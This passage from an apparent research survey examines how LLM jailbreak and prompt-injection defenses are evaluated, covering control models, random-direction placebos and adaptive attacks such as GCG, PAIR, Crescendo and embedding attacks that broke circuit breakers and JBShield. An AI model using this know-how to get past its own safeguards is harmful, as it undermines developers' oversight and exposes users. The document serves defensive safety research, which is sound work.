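| Model | Original (%) | Refusal training (%) | ReFAT (%) | Refusal training's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 23.4 | 8.3 | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.8 | 47.3 | 18.9 | 48% |
| Gemma-7B | 46.4 | 30.0 | 11.1 | 46% |

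Yu and colleagues wrote that refusal training often fails to improve robustness and sometimes hurts it. That fits their results for Llama-3 but not for Mistral or Gemma. On Mistral, refusal training cut the ASR of human-written jailbreak templates from 72.9% to 15.3%, and ReFAT cut it only a little further, to 6.5%. On Gemma, refusal training and ReFAT both ended at 9.9% on the same templates, so ReFAT's mechanism added no measurable benefit. Under GCG, however, the mechanism accounted for most of the gain on both Mistral and Gemma.

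The difference between models probably has to do with their earlier training. Without any attack, the original Mistral gave harmful answers to 41% of harmful requests and the original Llama-3 to 10%, so Mistral had more room to improve with further refusal training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Xie and colleagues' tests the original Llama-2 answered almost no plain harmful requests, and refusal training still stopped nearly all of the programming attacks.

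Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of training. The first used refusal training alone. The second added adversarial training on the embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The third also added their method, latent adversarial training, which searches for small changes to a model's activations that would bring out a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse despite them.

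A staged design credits each stage with what it adds to the stages before it. The researchers trained all three stages on Llama-2, but for Llama-3 they reported only the first and last. Llama-3's attack success rate, averaged over five attacks, was 21.8% for the original model, 7.2% after refusal training and 2.2% after the complete method. Refusal training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the reduction. The two kinds of adversarial training together account for the other 5 points, which can't be divided between them without results for the middle stage.

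The one exception to the average result is PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's ASR on Llama-3 from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the complete method lowered it to 3.3%. The adversarial stages therefore account for more than the whole gain against PAIR, since they also offset the increase from refusal training.

### Circuit breakers against refusal training

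Xie and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with refusal training, which bears on a comparison missing from Zou and colleagues' paper. On Llama-3, the circuit-breaker model had a lower attack success rate than the model with plain refusal training under all six attacks. GCG succeeded on 0% of requests against the circuit-breaker model and 62% against the refusal-trained one. The rates were 0.6% and 82.7% for prefilling, and 45.7% and 58.8% for the programming attack. Adding harmful prefixes to refusal training removed most of the difference under prefilling and nearly all of it under the programming attack, but GCG still succeeded half the time.

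On Llama-2, circuit breakers did better than refusal training against GCG, with an attack success rate of 24% compared with 42%. They did much worse against the programming attack, which succeeded on 42.1% of requests compared with 0.4% after refusal training.

The Llama-3 results are evidence that rerouting activations does more than plain refusal training, but they don't compare the two on the same data. Xie and colleagues say that their two refusal-training controls used DeepRefusal's training set, but they don't say this about circuit breakers. If they used the published circuit-breaker model or recipe, it was trained on up to 5,000 harmful requests, while the controls were trained on 2,000. Circuit-breaker training also uses harmful answers, which are absent from plain refusal training. The refusal training of Sheshadri and colleagues would be a better match because it penalizes harmful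 answers.

Xie and colleagues argue that circuit breakers protect models but greatly reduce their ability, citing a fall from 75.4% to 42.8% in Llama-3's accuracy on school mathematics. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because the scores they give for the circuit-breaker Llama-3 in mathematics and general knowledge match those for the circuit-breaker Mistral to two decimal places. For the closely related Llama-3.1, Yang and colleagues found a smaller fall, from 85.7% to 79.6%.

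### Simpler recipes that came close

DeepRefusal's lead looks smaller in a later test by another team. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested both DeepRefusal and refusal training with harmful prefixes. Averaged over six attacks, the ASR was 1.9% with DeepRefusal and 2.2% with refusal training on Llama-2, 1.8% and 2.2% on Llama-3, and 2.5% and 2.6% on Gemma2-2B. The original models averaged 14%, 11% and 41%, so the simpler method achieved at least 95% of DeepRefusal's reduction on each.

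Refusal training made the two Llama models more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Llama-2 answered 30% of them after refusal training and 60% with DeepRefusal, while Llama-3 answered 26% and 70%. DeepRefusal was clearly better at stopping attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, where 2.7% succeeded, compared with 9.0% after refusal training. It was also far better on Gemma2-9B, where refusal training had barely worked. The comparison used official models and recommended recipes, so the training data may have differed between the two methods.

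In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) controlled the data much more closely. They proposed choosing training prompts by difficulty. The model wrote 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and they counted how many were harmful. They discarded prompts that always or never worked, ranked the rest and trained the model on the hardest half, paired with safe answers it had written. One control used a random half of the same prompts with the same answers. Another used an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts and no jailbreaks.

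On jailbreak prompts held back from training, the ASR for Llama-3-8B was 11.5% for the original model, 12.8% after fine-tuning on the harmless prompts, 3.1% after the random half and 2.1% after the hardest half. The random half therefore lowered the ASR by 8.4 points, and choosing the hardest prompts lowered it by 1 more. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the random half did as well as the hardest (0.9% and 1.1%). The harmless prompts alone lowered that model's ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, so fine-tuning can change the result even if the data contain no harmful requests.

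These comparisons can't rule out an effect of difficulty, because both versions had ASRs close to zero, which left little room for improvement. When Gupta and colleagues mixed in harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, the ASR rose enough to show a difference. On the larger model, it was 7.9% with the random half and 5.1% with the hardest half. On the smaller one, it was 6.8% and 3.4%. Part of this gain may come from the models refusing more in general, since those trained on the hardest half also refused more of the harmless look-alikes.

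*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training examples in which the model reasons about safety at different lengths before it answers. Short reasoning did about as well as long reasoning. A researcher who tested only the long version against a model without this training could easily credit any improvement to the length of the reasoning.

### Making the control match

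The control needs the same harmless examples as the defense, as well as the same harmful requests. In one extreme result, when Yang and colleagues left out the harmless examples, nearly every attack on their models failed, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell to 0%. A control like that would have a lower ASR than almost any defense but be useless. The two versions should also start from the same model and have the same number of training steps and trainable parameters.

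*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison that meets most of these conditions. A recurrent-depth model passes text through the same layers several times, and it can stop refusing when run with fewer passes to save time. The researchers trained two versions from scratch with the same data, schedule and settings, using three random seeds for each. Training corrected the first version's output after the final pass and the second version's after a randomly chosen pass. With a single pass, the second version separated harmful from harmless requests better in all three runs, and the ranges for the two versions did not overlap.

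Most of the comparisons above rest on one training run per version, which is weak evidence for a small difference. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to measure how much chance matters. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model that differed only in the order of the safety training examples. The order accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded.

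The same study gives a reason to start the defense and its control from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). Two models that shared a pretraining run were jailbroken by nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models pretrained separately on the same data. Sharing a checkpoint lets researchers compare the two versions prompt by prompt and makes it less likely that a difference comes from quirks of the starting model.

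The three training runs by Sheshadri and colleagues suggest how much results vary by chance. For refusal training on Llama-3, the average attack success rate under GCG was 3.9%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, which implies that single runs typically land about 2 points from the average. Two runs of the same recipe could then easily differ by 3 points, which is as much as some mechanisms improve on refusal training.

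## Would any change of the same size have worked?

Even with matched training data, a mechanism may stop attacks for reasons unrelated to its design. For example, the refusal-training controls for DeepRefusal deleted nothing from the activations, so they can't show whether deleting some other direction during training would have protected the model just as well. Testing that requires a control closer to a placebo, which makes a change of the same size in the same place but leaves out the feature that is supposed to matter.

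Such a placebo can have a large effect because some attacks are fragile. GCG tunes a string of characters to one specific model, and almost any change to that model can stop the string from working. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a string that GCG had tuned to a defended model. The string worked on that model but failed on the original, so switching the defense off was enough to stop the attack.

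Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless prompts alone can also lower the attack success rate (ASR). If a defense relies on unusual training text, the matching placebo is equally unusual text about something else.

### Random directions in CounterSteer

CounterSteer defends against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material make a model act against its user. Prompt injection is a different threat from jailbreaking, but CounterSteer steers activations much as some jailbreak defenses do.

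To find a direction, Russinovich planted instructions in the results that software tools return to a model. Some of these the model followed and some it resisted. The fitted direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. When the defended model reads a tool result, the software moves the activations of every token away from that direction at a few layers:

h′ = |h| × (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

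In the formula, h is the activations at one layer and token, |h| is their length, and d is the fitted direction, with length 1. σ is the standard deviation of the activations along d in the fitting data, and α is the dose, which Russinovich chose separately for each model. The formula shifts h by ασ in the direction opposite to d and then restores its original length, so only the direction of h changes. If h has a length of 100 and the shift has a length of 50 at right angles to it, h turns by about 27 degrees.

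A random-direction control replaces d with a randomly chosen direction and keeps everything else the same, including the step length. Activations probably vary less along a random direction than along d, so recalculating σ for the random direction would shorten the step and make the control too weak.

On the data used for fitting, the attack success rate with random directions ranged from 0.0% to 47.7%, depending on the draw. A researcher who tested only one random direction could have concluded that the fitted direction was useless or that it was essential. Russinovich rightly concludes that a single random direction can't serve as a control.

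Another test used 141 cases in which a web page contained text meant to make the model call a tool of the attacker's choice. Attacks succeeded in 2.6% of cases with the fitted direction and in 19.1% with a matched random one. The model was probably gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, since only that model has enough random draws on record (at least nine, compared with three for Llama-3.1-8B).

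The undefended rate on 52 held-out cases of the same type was 98%. If it was similar for the 141 cases, the reduction splits roughly as follows:

95 = (98 − 19) + (19 − 3) = 79 + 16

A random disturbance would then account for about five sixths of the reduction. Some of that may come from the model failing to act, which it did more often with the random direction than with the fitted one.

The remaining 16 points are probably real, but the test had too few draws to establish that. Russinovich reports that the fitted direction's ASR was 4.7 standard deviations below the results for six random draws. That sounds decisive, but six draws give only a rough estimate of the spread. A permutation test, which asks how often a random direction would rank as well as the fitted one, gave a p-value of 0.125. With k random draws, the lowest p-value this test can give is:

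lowest p-value = 1 / (k + 1)

With seven random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, and the fitted direction got that value. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would take at least 19 random draws.

### The cost of a random push

Russinovich also measured how much random directions interfere with ordinary work. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the fitted direction lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by 14.5 points. Two random directions of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3 points. With about 55 tasks, these drops are roughly 8, 12 and 15 tasks, and neither random direction differed significantly from the fitted one. The results also come from an early run with a tight limit on the length of each turn, which Russinovich later replaced.

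Even so, the result suggests that much of the drop in task performance comes from disturbing the model at all, whatever the direction. The individual failures fit this explanation. Of the 8 tasks that failed with the fitted direction, 3 failed because the model used an unusual space character that kept the automatic checker from recognizing the answer. The original model often used the same character, so the push had only changed the outcome of some close choices. Only 1 of the 8 failures came from the model suppressing something it should have done.

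The size of the push matters for protection as well. As the dose rose from 3.0 to 8.06, the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b in AgentDojo fell from 31% to 8.5%, compared with 47.5% without the defense, and success on harmless tasks fell from 92% to 82% of the undefended level. A larger random push would probably also stop more attacks, so showing that the chosen direction matters requires a matching dose curve for random directions.

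Adding the fitted direction instead of subtracting it is a more discriminating test, because a disturbance can easily stop a model from carrying out a hidden instruction but is less likely to make it carry out more of them. When Russinovich did this, the ASR rose from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model. It also rose on two other models, and could not rise on the fifth, where every attack already succeeded. No matched random direction raised the ASR in any of the controls. These results are better evidence than the 141-case comparison that the fitted direction is related to obeying hidden instructions.

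A direction can also look meaningful but have no effect on attacks when used for steering. One candidate direction separated attacks cleanly in the activations, but steering along it left the attack success rate (ASR) at about 30%.

### A constitution and a handbook

If a defense fine-tunes a model on special text, the control should fine-tune it on other text. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built an unusually careful control of this kind in *Constitutional Adapters*. They trained small adapters on documents based on Claude's constitution, the AI company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. None of the documents contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

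Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the documents. About 2,000 were conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma, and about 16,300 were stories about an AI character who behaves as the constitution describes. For the control, the same model wrote the same number of each, based on an invented handbook about careful work. The handbook has sections on thoroughness and dealing with mistakes, but nothing about ethics, honesty or harm.

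The two sets had almost the same number of documents (18,281 and 18,289) and similar total lengths (45 and 46 million tokens). Lowet and Kurzeja also looked for wording patterns that would distinguish the two sets. In the constitution set, a third of the system prompts began with the same two-word label, so they removed documents until fewer than 1% did.

They trained the adapters on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, which has had no chat or safety training, then attached them to the finished chat model. The table gives the resulting ASR in percent, calculated from the reported changes and averaged over three training runs for each adapter. The "difference" adapter is the constitution adapter minus the handbook adapter.

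| Attack | Undefended | Handbook | Constitution | Difference | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense (asks how something was done historically) | 35 | 14 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in programming) | 25 | 34 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReNeLLM | 24 | 46 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pliny (two published templates) | 56 | 96 | 3 | 1 | 36 |
| PAIR | 44 | 99 | 19 | 3 | 26 |
| Crescendo (escalates over many turns) | 99 | 98 | 89 | 75 | 96 |
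| ActorAttack (approaches through related topics) | 95 | 89 | 77 | 59 | 90 |

Training on the handbook, a text about careful work, made four of the seven attacks much more successful, and PAIR then worked nearly every time. Lowet and Kurzeja relate this to earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can damage safety training.

The placebo changes the interpretation of the constitution's effect in opposite ways for different attacks. For PAIR and the past-tense attack, the gains over the undefended model split as follows:

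PAIR: 25 = (44 − 99) + (99 − 19) = −55 + 80

Past tense: 30 = (35 − 14) + (14 − 5) = 21 + 9

Against PAIR, the constitution's content more than made up for the damage that fine-tuning on this kind of text can do. Against past-tense requests, fine-tuning on a handbook that never mentions harm gave about two thirds as much protection as the constitution did.

The form of the adapter matters too. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second kind, which adds a learned direction to the activations at every layer, with a strength that depends on the text. Training it on the same handbook documents raised the past-tense ASR by 13 points instead of lowering it by 21. A placebo therefore has to match the defense in both adapter form and training data style.

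The handbook adapters were not perfectly matched to the constitution adapters. Lowet and Kurzeja decided when to stop training both kinds by checking how well the model predicted held-out constitution documents. All the constitution adapters trained for the full 16 passes through their data, while the handbook adapters stopped early. Lowet and Kurzeja also used constitution documents to choose the learning rate. Both choices could make the handbook adapter a weaker placebo than one with equal training.

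### What subtracting the control isolates

Lowet and Kurzeja also used the control as an ingredient of the defense. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix W as the product of two small matrices, B and A. They subtracted the handbook's change (K) from the constitution's (C) and applied the result with a strength α:

new weights = W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

The idea is that both adapters learned some of the same things, such as the tone and layout of text written by Claude Opus 5. If each change is a sum of shared and specific parts, the shared part cancels:

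(shared + constitution) − (shared + handbook) = constitution − handbook

Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter leaves the constitution's content combined with the negative of whatever is specific to the handbook. The effects of weight changes on the model also don't simply add up. The subtraction therefore creates a new defense, and measuring the effect of the constitution's content still requires comparing the two separate adapters.

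The difference adapter did better than the constitution adapter against PAIR and the two multi-turn attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether this was because the handbook adapter had learned to comply with everything, so that subtracting it added refusal. If so, applying the handbook adapter on its own with its sign reversed should have strengthened refusal, but it weakened the defense. For the adapters that edit activations, they also found that the handbook directions were almost exactly at right angles to the refusal direction. These results count against the simplest form of this explanation, although a change that weakens the defense on its own could still help when combined with the constitution adapter.

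The difference adapter may have been a stronger intervention than the constitution adapter simply because it was a larger change. If two changes have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their difference is about 1.4 times as long as either one. Lowet and Kurzeja varied the strength of the difference adapters but not of the constitution adapter alone. Scaling the constitution adapter up to the same size would show whether subtraction has an effect beyond added strength.

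The gain also varied a good deal from run to run. Against Crescendo, the three difference adapters lowered the ASR by 16, 22 and 34 points.

### A plain system prompt

A system prompt takes almost no effort to try, so it is a useful baseline for any defense that requires training. Lowet and Kurzeja tested a short safety instruction and a long summary of the constitution. They tried 20 versions of each and found little difference among the versions, so they are unlikely to have chosen a weak prompt.

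On short inputs, the safety prompt lowered the ASR for three of the four fixed attacks (past tense, CodeAttack and ReNeLLM) by an average of 22 points, compared with 23 for the difference adapter. A paper that tested only these attacks, and didn't test a safety prompt for comparison, would have made the adapter look necessary.

The prompt was much weaker against the attacks that adapt over several turns. It also failed on long inputs. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from the 1908 book *The Horse in History* between the system prompt and the attack. With enough padding, the prompted model did worse than an undefended model with the same padding, while the constitution and difference adapters kept working.

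The padded undefended model was an essential control because padding alone changed the results. The undefended ASR was 55% with no padding, 48% with 8,192 tokens and 64% with 65,536. Padding affected the other three attacks so strongly that Lowet and Kurzeja used only the Pliny templates, so the finding about long inputs is based on two templates.

They suspect that the model pays less attention to a system prompt as the text after it grows, whereas an adapter acts on every token. Repeating the instruction just before the attack would test this. If the protection returned, a developer could get much of the adapter's advantage on long inputs by moving the instruction later in the prompt.

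### Matching the placebo to the defense

A random direction can easily be too weak a control for defenses that make a change whose size depends on the input. To defend models that read images, Wei and colleagues measure how adding the image shifts the activations. If the part of that shift along a "jailbreak direction" is more than a fifth of the shift's length, their software subtracts that part.

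Running the same procedure with a random direction would do almost nothing, because the software would almost never reach its threshold. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, common for models of this size, a shift typically has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction. A fair placebo would take a step in a random direction, with the length calculated from the real jailbreak direction. The same problem would arise with DeepRefusal, where deleting a random direction would remove almost nothing.

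Wei and colleagues also tested a shift in the opposite direction. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they took harmful requests that the model had refused and moved the activations along the jailbreak direction. Between 67.7% and 80.1% of these requests then produced jailbreaks, depending on the dataset. These percentages measure how often the shift caused jailbreaks rather than how often the defense stopped attacks. They are evidence that the direction can affect refusal, but the strength of that evidence depends on the effect of a random shift of the same size. In the experiments by Lowet and Kurzeja, the handbook adapter weakened refusal with either sign, so an increase in jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that a direction is special.

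A fair comparison also requires searching random directions as thoroughly as fitted ones. For gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich examined at least 16 directions, 16 doses and 20 combinations or variants before settling on a configuration. The best of many candidates will look good on the data used to choose it, even if the candidates are random directions. One random direction brought the ASR to zero. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the fitted and random directions on one set of attacks and comparing them on another, as Russinovich did when testing the fitted direction.

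A defense that beats a fair placebo may still work for a broader reason than the one proposed. The handbook documents avoid moral dilemmas, so comparing against them can't show whether Claude's constitution matters or whether any stories about an AI behaving well would work as well. A third set of documents, based on a different moral code, could distinguish these explanations.

It is also useful to compare a defense with a simpler intervention that has a similar purpose. Lowet and Kurzeja also steered Qwen3.5-4B along an ordinary refusal direction computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Against PAIR, this lowered the ASR by 41 points, as much as the difference adapter, which used two sets of 18,000 documents. Against ActorAttack, steering along the refusal direction lowered the ASR by 7 points, while the difference adapter lowered it by 36.

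## Was the attack re-tuned to the defended model?

A control model or a random direction can isolate a mechanism only if the attack suits every version of the model in the comparison equally well. An attack tuned to the undefended model may have a lower attack success rate (ASR) on the defended one partly because it was not re-tuned. Tests of defenses fall into four levels by how far the tester adapts the attack, and a weak defense can look strong at every level.

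### Four levels of test

A static attack set, which takes the least effort, is a fixed list of prompts collected or computed before the defense existed. A defense can stop every prompt on the list and little else, especially if its developers trained it on similar ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an ASR of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The ASR rose to 96% when Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks against the same model.

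At the second level, researchers compute attacks on the undefended model and test them on the defended one. GCG strings are fragile, so they might fail just as often against a copy of the model fine-tuned on cooking recipes as against the defended model. Such a test partly measures how much the model has changed rather than how hard it is to attack.

Running a generic optimizer on the defended model avoids this problem, because the search gets its feedback from that model. But the search can fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor settings or too few steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) compares hand-designed attacks on image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard automated attack. Of the four defenses tested with both, AutoAttack only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

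The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defense works. Against MELON, a prompt-injection detector, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. But an adaptive attack can still be a poor test, because its designer may misjudge the defense's weak point, make a programming mistake or give up too early. Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 published defenses they examined, even though the defenses' own developers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks.

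### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned much of this by studying adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Papers in that field usually report the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, so a higher figure indicates a safer model, the opposite of ASR.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. The usual attacks failed against these defenses even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues developed new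 attacks that broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a classifier practices on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under an attack they had built for it. Athalye and colleagues brought the accuracy down to 30%. A classifier with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The apparent and actual contributions of thermometer encoding, in percentage points, were therefore:

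with the developers' attack: 80 − 47 = +33

with the re-tuned attack: 30 − 47 = −17

The combination probably did worse than adversarial training alone because the developers had trained the classifier against their own weak attack. PixelDefend, another of the seven, added nothing to adversarial training.

The developers' own results contained a clue. An attack computed on a different classifier and carried over had cut accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that had full access to the defended one. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the direct attack was evidently failing. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a failing attack:

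- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- Random guessing finds successful attacks that the search missed.
- Success does not rise when the attacker may change the image more.
- Success stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Similar checks can help with jailbreaks. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GCG always failed against the circuit-breaker Llama-3, but the programming disguise often worked. The check is less strict here because GCG only adds characters to the request, so the disguise is not simply a weaker form of it. Still, when a gradient-based search does so much worse than a ready-made disguise, its 0% success rate is weak evidence of the model's overall safety.

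By 2020, nearly all the defense papers that Tramèr and colleagues studied included an adaptive attack, but many reused one that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. In another paper, two standard versions of the same attack had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, although they normally differ by only a few points. When Tramèr and colleagues investigated the gap, they found that the attack code was missing a step. Their own attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

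They also state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. Surviving an attack that broke another defense is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even if the attack was adapted to the defense it broke.

Under attack, the accuracy of most of the 13 defenses fell to that of a baseline model. This is a stronger result than a successful attack alone, because it means the defense added no measurable robustness. ME-Net, which trains a classifier on images with missing pixels filled back in, was a partial exception. Its classifier resisted attacks somewhat even without the defense's other components. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testing such components separately can show where the robustness comes from.

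### Circuit breakers under a better-tuned attack

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers, which reroute the activations behind harmful text, against an embedding attack. The attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model, without having to find real words that produce them. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, considered the attack's reported success rates suspiciously low, because attacks with this much freedom reach 100% in other fields.

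They improved the optimization, chose a different starting point and sampled several answers during each attack. They did not tune any settings beyond that. The ASR of each version, in percent, was:

| Embedding attack | Circuit-breaker Mistral-7B | Circuit-breaker Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test by Zou and colleagues | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better optimization and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
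| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

None of the three changes exploits anything specific to circuit breakers. The improved attack is still a generic optimizer, so the original figures were low mainly because a generic attack had run badly. Only the third change, the extra answers, made the attack require more computation, and it accounts for about half of the total rise on each model.

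Schwinn and Geisler point out that the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. The same attack also had a 100% success rate on three undefended models, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and an early Mistral-7B. These are imperfect controls, because Zou and colleagues built the two circuit-breaker versions from other models. But the attack would very probably have reached 100% on those models too, in which case circuit breakers gave no measurable protection against this attack at this budget.

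The middle row of the table could be more informative, because neither defended model had reached 100% yet, but it has no undefended figures for comparison. Circuit breakers would have lowered the ASR by 38 points if the original Mistral had an ASR of 95% under that version of the attack, but would not have lowered it at all if the original had 57%.

The attack also requires the model's weights. Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can only send text, but recommend it as a sanity check for those models. It is a realistic threat to open models, which anyone can download.

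### Twelve defenses re-tested

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defenses for language models with four families of attack. One followed gradients, one used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, one had a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attempts, and one was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

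Only two of the 12 defenses were jailbreak defenses. RPO's developers optimized a protective text against known attacks, and RPO adds this text to the prompt. The reinforcement learning attack had a 98% success rate against RPO, and the gradient attack had 96%. Against circuit breakers, the reinforcement learning attack reached 100%. It writes ordinary text, so unlike the embedding attack, it is also a realistic threat to closed models.

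The other ten defenses were meant to stop prompt injection. Attack success rates against them range from 71% for PIGuard, a detector, to 100% for StruQ, a training method. These results support the general lesson about static tests, but they don't measure how well the defenses would stop jailbreaks.

The human contest also covered only prompt injection. On a selected set of its challenges, the participants together succeeded every time, and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison is between the combined efforts of hundreds of people and one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

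The reinforcement-learning attack falls between a generic optimizer and an attack designed around the defense. The method is general, but Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring rule for each defense. The attacking model had 160 tries at each request, in 32 sessions of five, and training improved it along the way. Its 100% success rate against circuit breakers and the single-digit averages that Zou and colleagues reported therefore come from attacks that differ in effort as well as method.

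### What a broken defense proves

The 100% result shows that circuit breakers do not reliably stop an attacker with these resources. They may still be useful, and may still work better than refusal training on the same data. The attacker gets 160 tries per request, so an undefended model and a defended one would both score 100% even if the first gave a harmful answer on the second try and the other only on the 150th.

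Nasr and colleagues say that they did not study how hard each defense was to break. They mainly compare their own results with those of the original papers, but showing how much harder a defense makes the attacker's job requires knowing how the undefended model fares under the new attack. They come closest to such a comparison with Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector. Their attack made the defended model carry out the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have. This is good evidence that Data Sentinel gave very little protection against this attack.

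When every version reaches 100%, researchers can still compare how much effort each one took. Let the cost of a model be the number of queries an attack needs to break half of the test requests. The effect of a defense then splits much as the fall in ASR does, except that the parts multiply:

cost(defended) / cost(undefended) = [cost(control) / cost(undefended)] × [cost(defended) / cost(control)]

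In an invented example, the attack needs 20 queries for the undefended model, 400 for a control with ordinary refusal training on the same data, and 500 for the defended model. The defense raises the cost 25-fold:

25 = 20 × 1.25

Refusal training multiplied the number of queries the attack needed by 20, and the mechanism raised that number by only another quarter. Neither a test with 20 queries nor one with 10,000 would show the mechanism's share of the increase. With 20, the attack might almost never break either trained model. With 10,000, it might break all three versions on every request, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the training had no effect.

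To have an equal budget against the defended model and the control, the attacker should get the same number of queries and answers per request, put the same effort into designing the attack, and tune it separately to each. If researchers spend three months on an attack against the defended model but run a stock attack on the control, the mechanism will look worse than it is. Using the stock attack on both may make the mechanism look better than it is, because it may happen to block that particular attack.

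Some security researchers would object that the attacker's effort is the wrong thing to measure. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues say that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't truly secure. Once an attack is published, later attackers can also use it without having to design it themselves.

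These are good reasons not to describe a modest increase in the effort an attack takes as security, especially for open models, which an attacker can work on privately for as long as they like. The number of queries matters more when each one goes through a company that can notice the pattern and close the account. Whether or not the added effort matters in practice, measuring it lets us compare a mechanism with its control after both have failed.

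Researchers also need to know whether they stopped an attack too soon. After breaking one image defense, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and restarted the search from ten random points. The model's accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, so running the same attack longer would probably have changed little. This check can't rule out that a different kind of attack would work better.

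### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a detector that checks a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak, and its full version also steers flagged prompts toward a safe answer. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B under their own adaptive attack, but did not describe the attack in detail or publish its code. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed new adaptive attacks and reached 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the full version.

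An adaptive attack may need several redesigns before it works. Against JBShield, the first design succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, the second up to 50.0% and the third up to 53.4%. If the researchers had stopped after the first, JBShield would have looked strong under an attack with full access to the model.

These percentages also leave out requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. The second design found candidates for 94 of 100 requests and the third for 88. The best version of the second design succeeded on 50% of its 94 requests and the best version of the third on 53.4% of its 88, which is 47 requests in both cases.

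Derya and Sunar did not run the same attack on Llama-3-8B without JBShield. In the best test of the third design, the detector flagged none of the 88 candidates, yet 41 of them failed to produce a harmful answer. The model might have resisted many of those 41 even without JBShield. Alternatively, having to avoid the detector may have made the attack worse at eliciting harmful answers, which would be a real benefit of JBShield. An undefended run with the same limit of 600 search steps would help distinguish these explanations.

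Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, RTV, and report that their best adaptive attack on it succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. It averaged 514.5 steps per request, compared with 39.6. The 39.6 average apparently omits the 12 requests for which the search found no candidate, because 12 full runs of 600 steps would alone bring the average over 100 requests to 72. If we include those requests, the attack on RTV took about 5 times as many steps per request and about 32 times as many per successful jailbreak.

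Most attacks on RTV used all or nearly all of their budget, so a larger budget might raise the 7%. RTV also failed to flag 21 of 50 prompts rewritten by PAIR, even though those prompts weren't adapted to RTV. The 7% was reported by RTV's own developers, as JBShield's 0% was by its developers.

### A guardrail that remembers earlier queries

Most guardrails are stateless, meaning they judge each query by itself. A stateful guardrail also groups similar queries from all users and judges each group. Grouping could expose an attacker who sends thousands of variations of one request.

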